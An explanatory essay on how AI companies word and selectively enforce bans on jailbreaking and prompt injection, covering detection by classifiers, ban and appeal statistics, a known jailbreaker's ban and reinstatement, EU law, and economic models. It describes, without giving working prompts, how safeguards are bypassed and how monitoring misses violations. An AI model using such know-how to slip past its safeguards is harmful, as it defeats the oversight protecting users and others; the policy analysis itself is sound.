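# Selective enforcement of AI usage policies and its effects on users, researchers and liability

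## What AI usage policies forbid and where the gray zone lies

Selective enforcement means acting against some known or detectable violations of a rule but not others of the same kind. Companies that offer AI models to the public enforce some of their rules this way, including the ban on bypassing a model's safeguards. People break that rule for amusement, to do harm, or to study how well the safeguards work. What happens to them depends on both the company's written rules and its actual practice, which often differ.

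A person who opens an account with an AI provider accepts its terms of service, the contract for using the product. The contract usually also binds the user to a usage policy, which lists permitted and forbidden uses. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), for instance, requires ChatGPT users to comply with the company's usage policies and allows OpenAI to close an account for a breach of either the terms or the policies. Developers largely choose for themselves which uses to prohibit. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), which uses data from 2023, reports that all ten leading developers it covers published their rules, but only three disclosed how they enforced them and only two gave users any justification when enforcing them.

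Technical safeguards, not the two documents themselves, block misuse. Developers train a model to refuse certain requests, and many add a safety classifier, a separate automated system that detects and blocks risky requests or outputs. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to do what these safeguards should prevent. In prompt injection, a related technique, someone plants instructions in material that the model will read, such as a web page, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. Red teaming means testing a system for flaws by acting as an adversary would, and it routinely involves jailbreaks. A ban on jailbreaking therefore covers testers as well as abusers unless it includes an exception.

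A model's safeguards do not block exactly what the contract forbids. A filter may stop a nurse's legitimate question about overdoses, and Anthropic accordingly concedes in its *Usage Policy* that a block "does not by itself indicate a violation". A forbidden request may also get through because no safeguard catches it, in which case the user has broken the policy without bypassing anything. The circumvention clause links the two by making it a breach of contract to bypass a model's safeguards, filters or limits. If the clause is broadly worded, the breach does not depend on what the model produces. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot to make it swear has breached such a clause, just as someone looking for a poison recipe has.

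### The circumvention clauses now in force

OpenAI's terms cover individual users. Businesses and developers come under a separate contract, OpenAI's *Services Agreement*, which contains nearly the same bypass clause. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, applies one policy to everyone who submits inputs to its products. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) covers Gemini and the company's other generative tools, and a help page with almost the same title, Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, describes how the company enforces it. SpaceXSI, formerly xAI, runs the chatbot Grok. SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) lists forbidden conduct, and SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) sets out the company's powers over consumer accounts.

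| Provider | Date of the text | Conduct forbidden | Exception | When the provider may act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | January 1, 2026 | Bypassing "any protective measures or safety mitigations" | None in the terms | It determines that the user breached the terms or could cause harm |
| Anthropic | Current in December 2026 | Intentionally bypassing guardrails, with jailbreaking and prompt injection as examples | Prior authorization from Anthropic | It suspects a violation |
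| Google | December 17, 2024 | Generating or distributing content that facilitates circumvention of safety filters | Google "may make exceptions", on scientific grounds among others | It confirms a violation; restrictions may follow repeated ones |
| SpaceXSI | August 14, 2026 (policy); October 27, 2026 (terms) | "Jailbreaking, adversarial prompting, or prompt injection" | Membership of an official red team, or written consent | It determines a breach at its sole discretion, without notice |

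OpenAI's ban appears in a line about disrupting the service, next to rate limits, and does not use the word "jailbreak". The word "any" makes it broad. SpaceXSI names methods, including adversarial prompting, which the policy does not define. That term could cover every prompt written in the hope of making the model fail, including those that do not work. Google's wording is the oddest of the four. Read literally, it concerns content that helps people get past filters, but its own example is manipulating the model to violate Google's policies, which is jailbreaking. Google removes most of the doubt on its help page, where it counts attempts to circumvent safety protections as signs of misuse.

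The exceptions differ more than the bans do. Anthropic and SpaceXSI both require permission in advance. SpaceXSI's requirement has become more formal: the earlier text, xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy*, required the company's "official blessing", while the current one requires "official written consent". Google's exception has no application procedure. The company may excuse conduct on educational, documentary, scientific or artistic grounds, or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm, but the wording doesn't oblige it to. Google announced this language in *We’re updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, where it also said that the update changed nothing about enforcement. If both statements are accurate, Google was already making such exceptions before it put them in writing.

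Companies differ in how much discretion they reserve when enforcing their policies. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* allowed the company to act "if we learn that you have violated" the rules. The current version allows it to act if it suspects a violation, which is a much lower threshold, although the possible responses now begin with a warning. SpaceXSI goes further and reserves the right to suspend access for any reason or none, where the law permits, but it promises residents of the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland that it will act only on a "reasonable and valid basis". Google's written terms are the mildest because notices come first, but its restrictions can extend to a person's whole Google account, which for many people includes their email.

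Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, the files that let anyone run them on their own machines. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, released with the model in April 2025, forbids any action "to intentionally circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures". If someone runs the model privately, Meta has no account to suspend and can only invoke the license. Meta also sells access to models on its own servers, where its position is closer to that of its rivals. The August 5, 2026 terms for that service incorporate a separate acceptable use policy and let Meta expressly permit what the terms otherwise restrict, according to the copy on ConductAtlas, a site that compares versions of such documents.

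People who use Grok inside the social network X are covered by X's terms, not SpaceXSI's. In December 2025, PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that X's new terms, effective January 15, 2026, would explicitly forbid "jailbreaking", a change noticed by Pliny the Liberator, who is well known among jailbreakers. X's *Updates to our Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) was less specific, mentioning users' responsibility for their prompts and outputs and added prohibitions against interfering with X's services. X revised its terms again, effective October 9, 2026. The changes described in X's *Updates to our Terms of Service* (2026) concern courts, jury trials and features that act on a user's behalf, so the jailbreaking ban presumably stands.

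### What makes a gray zone a tolerated one

The tolerated gray zone is conduct that the written terms forbid, or may forbid, and that the provider has not authorized but usually does not punish. This definition depends on both the wording of the terms and how the provider enforces them, and it is easy to overlook one of the two.

Suppose a university researcher wants to know how reliably a chatbot refuses dangerous requests. The researcher opens an ordinary account without asking anyone's permission. For the first month, the researcher types plainly worded requests that the model ought to refuse and records the replies. In the second month, the researcher tries jailbreaks to see whether the model still refuses. The researcher then publishes a paper under their own name that identifies the chatbot.

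The rule is vague about the first month. If the model refuses a plain request, nobody has bypassed anything, and if it complies, the safeguard failed without much help. Yet Anthropic's clause includes "instructing the model to produce harmful outputs" among the ways of bypassing guardrails, and a plain request for something harmful might fit those words. The word "intentionally" suggests the opposite reading, since the researcher is measuring the guardrail and may well hope that it holds. Careful readers could disagree. But a vague rule does not by itself mean that violations are tolerated, since a provider could read its clause broadly and ban everyone that reading covers.

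In the second month, little doubt remains about the policy's text, and the main question is what the provider knows. If its monitoring misses the jailbreaks, the account stays open, but the provider hasn't tolerated them. Once the paper is published and the company's staff have read it and could match it to an account, leaving that account open begins to look like a decision. Even then, an outsider can't be sure, because the company may have read the paper and never looked for the account.

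The same prompts would have complied with the policy if the researcher had obtained Anthropic's authorization beforehand. Anthropic runs verification programs that let approved users work with adjusted safeguards in cybersecurity and the life sciences. The index page of its *Safeguards* help collection also lists articles on exceptions to the policy and on a model safety bug bounty, which pays outsiders for valid reports of flaws. If the account is closed, an authorized researcher can cite that permission, while one who had merely gone unpunished has nothing to cite. An employee's encouragement may not help either, since SpaceXSI expressly excludes its staff's statements and comments from the contract.

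Most of these situations look the same to the researcher, because the account keeps working. Under Google's text, the company may also have silently decided to treat the work as a scientific exception.

Some conduct in the gray zone is clearly forbidden by the terms, such as open jailbreaking by a named academic, and the researcher's only protection is the provider's choice not to enforce them. Other conduct, such as plain refusal testing, may or may not be forbidden, so the researcher can also argue about the wording. A provider that tolerates such conduct can still block the prompt or send a notice while leaving the account open. Google's procedure allows for this, since restrictions become possible only after repeated violations.

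A provider can stop tolerating violations without changing its rules. OpenAI and SpaceXSI both stipulate that failing to enforce a term does not waive their right to enforce it later. In December 2025, Reddit banned a forum devoted to ChatGPT jailbreaks. PiunikaWeb reported that the notice cited an existing rule, which usually covers interference with the normal use of the site, and that users complained they had received no warning. Reddit was enforcing its own rules, not an AI provider's, but people who rely on a provider's tolerance face the same risk of sudden enforcement.

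### The same researcher under each provider's terms

The jailbreaks breach OpenAI's terms as written, even when done for research. The first month's work may also breach them if the researcher uses a script to collect replies from ChatGPT, because the consumer terms separately forbid extracting output automatically. Moving to the developer interface would ease that problem, since the business agreement allows data extraction through the means the service provides, but the bypass clause would still apply.

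Under Anthropic's policy, a researcher who jailbreaks its models without authorization is in breach. The policy has an exception for security research, but it is in the section on breaking into computer systems, while the ban on jailbreaking is in a separate section on abuse of Anthropic's platform. Anthropic also forbids using its products to circumvent the guardrails of other services, so a researcher who asks Claude to write jailbreaks for a competitor's model may breach both companies' policies.

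The researcher has the best argument under Google's wording, because testing refusals for a published paper is a very clear scientific consideration. Google still has discretion over whether to accept that argument. The researcher would be wise to keep the work off the Google account that holds their correspondence, though the policy also applies to a second account.

SpaceXSI's policy is the least favorable to the researcher. The whole project, perhaps including the first month, could fairly be called adversarial prompting, and a university's own red team hardly counts as "official" under the exception. Without written consent, the researcher depends on the company choosing not to enforce its ban. Using Grok on X instead would only replace this ban with X's.

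The situation is nearly reversed when researchers run Llama 4 on a university computer. The policy still forbids deliberate circumvention, and Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* has an entry for researchers and academic institutions that are unsure whether the license or the policy permits their use. But Meta doesn't receive the prompts, so it would probably first learn of the jailbreaks from the published paper.

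## How providers detect violations and decide whom to punish

On a hosted service such as ChatGPT or Claude, the provider receives every prompt and can screen it automatically. The consequences of a violation depend on the provider's choices, from what it screens for to how it handles appeals. Anthropic publishes counts of its bans, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes enough to show how many violations it detects but does not act on.

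### From the first flag to the appeal

Anthropic's safety classifiers are Claude models, some prompted and others specially trained, that each monitor for a particular type of violation during the conversation, according to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). For child sexual abuse material, the company also uses hash matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of an uploaded image with those of known illegal images. OpenAI uses a similar mix of classifiers, hash matching, blocklists and reasoning models, according to its *Transparency & content moderation* (2026).

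A hash match leaves the provider little to interpret. A classifier's result is less certain, so the provider has to choose how suspicious a conversation must look before the system flags it. Suppose 1,000 conversations in a million break the rules, and a classifier catches 95% of those but also flags 1% of the innocent ones. It will flag 950 violations and 9,990 innocent conversations, so fewer than one flag in ten will be correct. A provider that banned every flagged user would mostly ban people who had done nothing wrong. It can require stronger evidence before flagging a conversation, but will then miss more violations, or it can add a second check. Either way, some violations will go unpunished even if the provider wants to punish them all.

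Human investigators also look for violations. In its report for 2024, OpenAI described assigning investigators to particular services and harms, such as fraud. Anthropic's threat intelligence team published a report in September 2026 on activity it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026), the cases fell into seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, conventional weapons, biological misuse, fraud, and illicit distillation, which means training a rival model on Claude's outputs without permission. Anthropic banned the accounts in every case. Jailbreaking is not a separate area on that list, although some of these users may well have jailbroken a model. Investigators assigned to fraud have little reason to look up an academic's account.

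Reports from the public are a third source, and possibly a weak one. In September 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, used an account posing as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin to submit 20 reports of harmful ChatGPT answers through OpenAI's reporting form. OpenAI answered one of them, according to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. The test was small, and staff may have read reports that they didn't answer. In some conversations the testers had also used a pretext when ChatGPT didn't readily answer. OpenAI's terms arguably forbid that, so the test itself falls in the gray zone.

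Once a system has flagged a request, the mildest response is to refuse it. The provider may instead reroute the request to a weaker model than the one the user chose. Both measures affect a single answer, not the account, so a mistake does the user relatively little harm. OpenAI includes neither in its examples of enforcement actions, which begin with restrictions on the account. Users may not notice a limit, as with the covert ones that Anthropic placed on Claude Fable 5.

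Action against the account is more serious, and can be a warning, a temporary suspension or a permanent ban. By 2024, OpenAI had an automated system that tracked each account's violations and sent warnings, and the accumulated record could lead to termination. A provider with such a system must decide how many violations to allow, how much each should count, and when to involve a person. The last decision is delicate because plaintiffs have already sued over accounts that a provider had flagged.

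OpenAI names three factors that it weighs when choosing a measure: legal requirements, the severity of the violation, and past or repeated violations. The list is not exhaustive, but it doesn't include the user's purpose. This is a problem for university researchers who jailbreak chatbots to test their refusals. A careful test requires many attempts on dangerous subjects, since harmless requests reveal little about refusals, so the researcher's account history shows severe and repeated violations. A reviewer who sees only the prompts could easily mistake the researcher for a determined abuser, while someone who jailbreaks a chatbot once to make it swear would look harmless.

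OpenAI also keeps discretion at nearly every later stage. Its team "may" review flagged content, and the company "may" notify the user with reasons and reassess the decision after an appeal. It does commit to reversing the action if the appeal succeeds. A user can appeal by email or through the support service, but OpenAI warns that misusing the complaints process can lead to further action. The researcher would presumably use the appeal to explain the purpose of the work, perhaps for the first time. OpenAI allows for additional information at this stage, but a reviewer could accept the explanation and still find that the jailbreaks broke the terms.

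### What the ban counts measure

Anthropic publishes totals for bans, appeals and successful appeals every half-year. It reported banning 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024 and 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). It then reported 1.45 million bans in the second half of 2025 and 11.4 million, nearly eight times as many, in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Reversals | Appeals as a share of bans | Reversals as a share of appeals |
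|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

The 2026 total works out to about 63,000 bans a day. Staff could hardly have studied each account first, so automated systems presumably made, or nearly made, most of the decisions. Appeals arrived at about 2,200 a day, which people could plausibly review, but Anthropic doesn't say in its published figures who judges them or by what standard.

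The last column is not enough to calculate an error rate. In late 2025 Anthropic received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans, or about 3.3% of those appealed. If that rate held for all 1.45 million bans, about 47,000 were wrong. If everyone who didn't appeal deserved the ban, only the 1,700 were wrong, or roughly 0.12%. The published figures don't favor either estimate, and the true number could lie outside that range.

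People who appeal are not a random sample of those banned. Someone who runs hundreds of automated accounts may abandon them all without appealing, while a person who has lost months of work has a strong reason to appeal. An innocent user might also give up or open another account. Reviewers make mistakes in both directions, and they may be lenient and restore the account of someone who did break a rule. The jump in successful appeals to 10.6% in 2026 is therefore hard to interpret. Anthropic may have wrongly banned more people, or begun to review appeals more carefully or more generously.

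The totals are also a poor measure of tolerance. Calculating the share of known violations that Anthropic left unpunished requires the number it detected and the number of those that led to no action, and Anthropic publishes neither. The 1.45 million bans of late 2025 could cover nearly everyone the company caught, or it could have let off ten times as many. The totals exclude warnings and suspensions, so an account that wasn't banned may still have received a milder penalty.

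Anthropic also doesn't break down the bans by reason. In its two 2025 reports, the company mentioned only its Usage Policy as the basis for enforcement. In the two from 2026, it added its consumer and commercial terms and its policy on supported regions. The same total could therefore include people who jailbroke Claude and people who used it from a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it. If the counting changed with the wording, these added grounds may explain part of the increase since 2024. Some of the increase must also come from the growth of the business. The number of people banned for jailbreaking could have risen or fallen over the same period.

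Providers sometimes detect violations late, after the customers responsible have already paid them. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it estimated that customers who had broken its rules brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of the year, before it limited or ended their access. Revenue for that period was $33.242 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026), so these customers paid roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that the company expanded its detection and enforcement systems in August and September and warned investors that users could return through replacement accounts.

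Evidently, not all of these were throwaway accounts. The estimate doesn't show that Anthropic knew about the violations while the customers were paying. It includes only customers the company eventually identified, and Anthropic expects to revise it as monitoring improves. Because some banned users open replacement accounts, the number of bans also differs from the number of people banned.

OpenAI's figures can't be properly compared with Anthropic's figures for worldwide bans. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives totals for government requests and child-safety reports but none for bans or appeals. The company does publish data on enforcement in the European Union. According to its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, however, it records warnings under the heading for suspensions and counts each measure separately when one piece of content leads to several.

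Child safety is an exception to this lack of detail. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI made 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearinghouse for reports of child sexual abuse material, and Anthropic made 15,079. Anthropic also separates reports that came from matching known images from those in which a classifier identified new ones. Neither company publishes similar figures for violations of the circumvention clause.

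### The ban and reinstatement of Pliny

In 2025, OpenAI banned Pliny the Liberator, the jailbreaker who spotted the change in X's terms, then reinstated the account later that year. Pliny publishes jailbreaks openly under that name, so OpenAI is more likely than in most cases to have linked the jailbreaks to the account.

The ban shows that being well known does not make a jailbreaker immune. The reinstatement is more informative because it required OpenAI to reverse a decision. Outsiders are unlikely to see much clearer evidence that OpenAI tolerates a famous jailbreaker.

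Even so, the sequence of events fits several explanations. An automated system may have banned the account for something other than jailbreaking, and a reviewer may then have found that the accusation was wrong. OpenAI may have decided that the jailbreaks were useful to it, or that the bad publicity from banning Pliny would outweigh the benefit. It could also have given permission privately, which would make the later jailbreaks authorized rather than tolerated. Outsiders would see much the same ban and reinstatement in each case.

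An unknown user can infer even less from the reinstatement, because Pliny has a large audience and banning someone like that attracts attention that an ordinary appeal does not. Someone with an identical chat history and no followers might have stayed banned. OpenAI could also ban Pliny again.

### What EU law requires when a provider restricts an account

The European Union's Digital Services Act limits the discretion of online intermediaries, which are services that carry, store or help people find information. Article 14 requires them to explain in their terms how they moderate content, including their use of algorithms and human review. When they enforce their restrictions, they must be "diligent, objective and proportionate" and take account of users' fundamental rights, such as freedom of expression.

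Article 17 requires hosting services, meaning those that store information at a user's request, to explain individual decisions to the user in a clear and specific statement of reasons. The duty applies when a service removes or demotes content, or suspends or closes an account, because the user's content was illegal or broke the terms. The service must give the facts it relied on, the law or contractual term it believes the user broke, and the ways to challenge the decision. Where relevant, it must also disclose that it used automated means. A researcher who received such a statement would at least learn whether the jailbreaks were the reason for the ban.

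Online platforms, which are hosting services that also spread users' content to the public, have further duties unless they are small businesses. Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain for free and forbids platforms to decide complaints by automated means alone. Under Article 21, users can take the dispute to a certified outside body, but its decision doesn't bind either side.

Article 14 restrains arbitrary enforcement more than selective enforcement. Its proportionality requirement seems to favor a researcher who contests a permanent ban, particularly if a warning would have been enough. The requirement to be objective could help someone whom a provider punished while sparing others who did the same. But the Act doesn't require a provider to punish every breach of its terms, and a provider that pursues the most harmful cases first can reasonably describe that as proportionate.

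It is less clear how much of this applies to a chatbot. Legislators designed the Act for services that handle other people's content, and a private conversation with a model fits that description poorly. Anthropic accepts that "some aspects" of Claude.ai fall within the Act and reports only on those. OpenAI's European report covers ChatGPT, its search function, the catalog of customized chatbots, a developer forum and the video tool Sora 1. However, OpenAI says that users can challenge "certain" moderation decisions. A user banned over a publicly shared chatbot has a much stronger claim to the Act's protections than one banned over prompts that nobody else saw.

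*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on August 31, 2026. Under the Digital Services Act, only search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU can receive this status. ChatGPT's search function had about 185.6 million in the six months to September 30, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page. ChatGPT is the first generative AI service in the Act's strictest tier, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU*.

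The designation requires OpenAI to assess risks to society and undergo independent audits, and an auditor could in principle examine how consistently it enforces its terms. Search engine status does not by itself entitle a banned user to a statement of reasons, which is a duty of hosting services, or to a complaint procedure, which is a duty of online platforms. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect many such questions to remain open until the Commission begins supervising the service.

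Social media users can already take disputes to the outside bodies, with mixed results. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes a large number of default decisions, in which the platform never sent the disputed content and the Centre found for the user on procedural grounds. Many of those users told the Centre that the process had fallen short of their expectations. The Centre also called on platforms to let people in the EU challenge account suspensions. In a dispute over a jailbreaking ban, the body could likewise hardly judge the case if the provider withheld the flagged conversation and the user had lost access to it along with the account.

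## Why a provider may prefer a broad ban that it enforces selectively

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, forbid "circumventing our safeguards" and "unsolicited safety testing". The second phrase seems to cover even testing whether a model refuses a request, which doesn't bypass any safeguards. Yet the section on training rival models permits using OpenAI's models for research and for "model evaluation and benchmarking". A safety benchmark is both an evaluation and a safety test, so it is unclear whether OpenAI allows one. OpenAI could clarify this in one sentence. A provider might have several reasons to keep such a ban broad and leave some violations unpunished, and different evidence would support each.

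### Violations that nobody catches or reviews

The simplest explanation is that providers can't catch or review every violation. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which is mainly about violence, describes how trained reviewers assess flagged activity in context. They can find a violation, escalate the case, or dismiss or deprioritize it as "low risk or non-violative". That wording would allow a reviewer to set aside a conversation that broke the rules because it posed little danger. This would be a choice about which violations to pursue, which any organization with limited staff has to make.

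If providers left violations unpunished only because of limited capacity, most unpunished violations would be ones that nobody had examined, and the share of violations that went unpunished would fall as detection improved. An academic who published jailbreaks would lose their account once someone at the company linked the paper to it. Evidence that staff knew of a clear violation, had time to act and still left the account open would count against this explanation. OpenAI's reinstatement of Pliny the Liberator might be such a case, but the company's reasons are unknown.

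Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, found that users regularly violated AI companies' terms, yet no model developer had sought damages or a court order over a violation. They suspect that the companies doubt their terms would hold up in court. This could well explain the lack of lawsuits, but not why a violator's account stays open, because a provider can suspend an account without going to court.

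### The cost of writing precise rules

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares rules, whose content lawmakers fix before people act, with standards, whose content courts settle afterward. A speed limit is a rule, and a ban on driving unreasonably fast is a standard. Rules typically cost more to create but less to interpret and apply, so a precise rule is worth writing if the same question comes up often enough. For example, a rule that costs an extra $100,000 to write and saves $50 per case pays for itself after 2,000 cases.

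Jailbreaks are common, so a precise rule seems likely to save work overall if it stays suitable for long enough, but AI products change quickly. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) added a section on attacks against computers and networks, partly because the models had become much better at carrying out tasks on their own. A detailed rule written for chatbots might have needed replacing before it had saved as much work as it took to write.

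The circumvention clause falls between Kaplow's categories of rules and standards. It is worded as a very simple rule, and most users can tell what "do not jailbreak" forbids. But simple rules tend to forbid harmless conduct along with the harmful kind, and if reviewers excuse the harmless cases, the provider is in practice applying a standard. The provider saves money on drafting, but its reviewers have more judgments to make and its users have to guess what those judgments will be.

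The same Anthropic announcement contains the clearest statement by a provider in favor of starting with a broad ban. Anthropic said that its prohibition on all lobbying and campaign content had seemed appropriate "given the unknown risks" to democratic processes. Users complained that the ban also blocked policy research, civic education and political writing, and Anthropic then narrowed it to deceptive or disruptive uses and the targeting of voters. This is what one would expect if precise rules were hard to write at first and became easier as the company learned where the harm lay.

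The ban on jailbreaking hasn't narrowed in the same way, despite years of experience with jailbreaks. The effort of drafting an exception can't be the only obstacle, at least at OpenAI, whose changelog lists 14 revisions of its usage rules since February 2021. Deciding who counts as a good-faith researcher, and checking the claims of everyone who says they are one, probably takes far more work than writing the exception.

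### Keeping the right to act later

Copyright owners have long faced a similar choice. *Tolerated Use* (2008), by the legal scholar Tim Wu, describes the spread of uses that technically infringe copyright but that owners put up with. Wu saw an "opt-in" system emerging, in which an owner does nothing until a particular use seems worth objecting to. His 2007 Slate article of the same name describes media companies waiting to see whether an infringement does harm before they take legal action. NBC first told YouTube to remove its clips, then changed its mind and began supplying them. Warner Bros. threatened teenagers who ran Harry Potter fan sites in 2001 and later left most such sites alone, but it still ordered sites to stop if they were erotic or if they were large and sold unauthorized merchandise.

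An AI provider has an even stronger reason to wait, because the same jailbreak can be harmless on one model and dangerous on a more capable successor. OpenAI's stated reasons are similar. It says it revises its rules as it learns, sometimes because they are too restrictive and sometimes to protect users better, and it reserves "all rights to withhold access" where it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service, its users or anyone else. According to its changelog, in late 2022 OpenAI stopped making developers wait for approval of their applications, then stopped requiring them to register, and relied on monitoring instead.

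*One-Sided Contracts in Competitive Consumer Markets* (Bebchuk and Posner, 2006) offers a reason why a company might keep a right it seldom uses. Courts can't observe everything they would need to know to enforce a balanced contract, so some customers could exploit its terms. If the company cares more about its reputation than those customers do about theirs, a one-sided contract can work better, because the company will still tend to treat honest customers fairly. In the AI case, a clause protecting "good-faith research" would let any abuser claim to be a researcher, and a court might struggle to disprove the claim. Under a flat ban, the provider can excuse the real researchers without having to argue with the abusers.

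This argument depends on mistreated customers being able to damage the company's reputation, so it is stronger for people with an audience, such as Pliny, than for an unknown graduate student.

If flexibility were the main motive, providers would tend to end their tolerance when the danger changed, such as when a stronger model came out. They could also say openly what they currently tolerate while reserving the right to change it. Wu proposes a similar "no action policy" for copyright, in which owners announce uses they won't pursue. Such a policy is close to a written exemption, and a provider that rejected even a version it could revoke on notice would presumably have a reason other than flexibility for its silence.

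### Free testing and wider use

A violation can also benefit the company whose rules it breaks. The comic rock band Guyz Nite made a music video entirely from clips of the *Die Hard* films and posted it on YouTube. According to Slate, the legal department of 20th Century Fox had the video taken down, and the marketing department then offered to pay the band to put it back up.

Economists have modeled the same trade-off for software. *Software Piracy* (Conner and Rumelt, 1991) found that a firm can sometimes earn more, and charge less, by not protecting its program against copying, even when piracy is widespread. The result depends on a network externality, meaning that each additional user makes the program more valuable to the others. Buyers value a program that many people already know because it saves them effort in learning and customizing it, and pirates add to the number of people who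 know it. *Selective Enforcement of Copyright as an Optimal Monopolistic Behavior* (Ben-Shahar and Jacob, 2004) goes further, treating selective enforcement as a monopolist's deliberate strategy and linking it to how hard it is for rivals to enter the market.

Selective enforcement doesn't always help the seller. In the model in *Does Copyright Enforcement Encourage Piracy?*, a copyright holder that pursues only its most valuable buyers, such as companies and governments, has an incentive to raise prices so far that it drives other buyers to piracy. Extending enforcement to more buyers can then increase both profits and the benefit to consumers.

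The piracy models fit jailbreaking only loosely, because a software pirate pays nothing and costs the seller almost nothing, while a jailbreaker usually has an account, perhaps a paid one, and uses the provider's computing power with every attempt. Jailbreaking may still attract attention and keep enthusiasts from moving to a competitor, but free testing is the more plausible benefit. If the provider's systems or staff notice the prompts, the provider can learn from them even if the tester never reports the flaw.

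Evidence that a provider tolerates some jailbreakers because their tests are useful would include staff using unauthorized jailbreaks to repair safeguards while leaving the jailbreakers' accounts open. The evidence would be stronger if the provider was more lenient toward people who found new flaws than toward people who copied old ones. If the provider treated both groups alike, the value of their tests probably had little to do with its decisions.

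### Different messages for users and reviewers

Criminal lawyers have argued for centuries over whether the law should excuse people who commit crimes under duress. Punishing someone for giving in to a threat seems unfair when the judge might have given in too. But if people know in advance that the law will excuse them, they have less reason to resist. Dan-Cohen (1984), in *Decision Rules and Conduct Rules*, imagines the public and officials in separate soundproof chambers. The public hears only conduct rules, which guide behavior, and officials hear only decision rules, which guide their judgments. Lawmakers could then forbid the crime without exception and tell judges to excuse duress, and neither message would weaken the other. Dan-Cohen calls this acoustic separation and argues that real societies have some of it, because some legal messages are more likely to reach one group than the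 other.

AI providers also partly separate what they tell users from what they tell reviewers. Users read the usage policy, while OpenAI's reviewers also receive training on the company's "protocols". A provider could publicly forbid all jailbreaking and privately instruct reviewers not to act against careful academics, so that abusers couldn't learn which excuse works. But users see some of the results, and Dan-Cohen acknowledges that people might guess the decision rules from patterns of outcomes. Jailbreakers who know that Pliny got an account back can try to do the same.

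The comparison with duress fails because lawmakers would prefer that nobody commit a crime, even under threat, while a provider that benefits from free testing wants good researchers to break its written rule. If the provider hides its leniency, it will discourage cautious researchers who take contracts seriously. Secrecy would therefore suggest that it worries more about abusers than about losing tests. Internal instructions more lenient than the published policy would be the best evidence that a provider sends separate messages inside and outside the company, particularly if it had tried to keep those instructions from users.

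A broad written ban can also reassure policymakers, even if the company rarely enforces it. Henderson and Lemley report that companies present their terms to officials as important tools against misuse. When a US agency asked in 2024 about the risks that openly available models pose to rights and safety, Meta cited the uses that its Llama 2 policy prohibited. A broad ban may also help the company defend itself in court.

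### A small model of the provider's choice

Suppose that a provider chooses among three policies for the coming year. Under strict enforcement, it automatically bans every account flagged for jailbreaking. Under selective enforcement, it keeps the broad ban but has reviewers excuse harmless cases. Under a written exemption, reviewers do the same work, and the terms also promise not to punish research that meets stated conditions. The costs and benefits are as follows:

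- *G* is the number of good-faith researchers who would test the model if they knew their accounts were safe.
- *v* is the value to the provider of one researcher's findings.
- *q* is the share of those researchers who test anyway under selective enforcement.
- *B* is the business and goodwill lost by banning harmless users.
- *R* is the cost of reviewing flagged accounts.
- *F* is the cost of writing and administering the exemption.
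- *M* is the harm done by abusers who use the exemption as cover.
- *L* is the expected loss from having promised to leave some conduct alone that later proves dangerous.

To keep things simple, assume that no researcher tests under strict enforcement and that reviewers judge correctly, apart from the impostors counted in *M*. Abusers who escape detection do the same harm under every policy, so they don't affect the comparison. The provider's net benefit is then:

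- Strict enforcement: −*B*
- Selective enforcement: *qGv* − *R*
- Written exemption: *Gv* − *R* − *F* − *M* − *L*

Selective enforcement is better than strict enforcement when *qGv* + *B* > *R*. The exemption is better than selective enforcement when (1 − *q*)*Gv* > *F* + *M* + *L*. The left side of the second condition is the value of the tests that uncertainty prevents, and the right side is the total loss from the promise.

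In a hypothetical case, 200 researchers each have findings worth $10,000, and 70% of them are willing to accept the risk of selective enforcement.

| Invented example, thousands of dollars | Strict enforcement | Selective enforcement | Written exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of testing | 0 | 1,400 | 2,000 |
| Lost business and goodwill (*B*) | −500 | 0 | 0 |
| Review (*R*) | 0 | −600 | −600 |
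| Writing and administration (*F*) | 0 | 0 | −300 |
| Abusers using the exemption (*M*) | 0 | 0 | −400 |
| Lost freedom to act (*L*) | 0 | 0 | −200 |
| **Net benefit** | **−500** | **800** | **500** |

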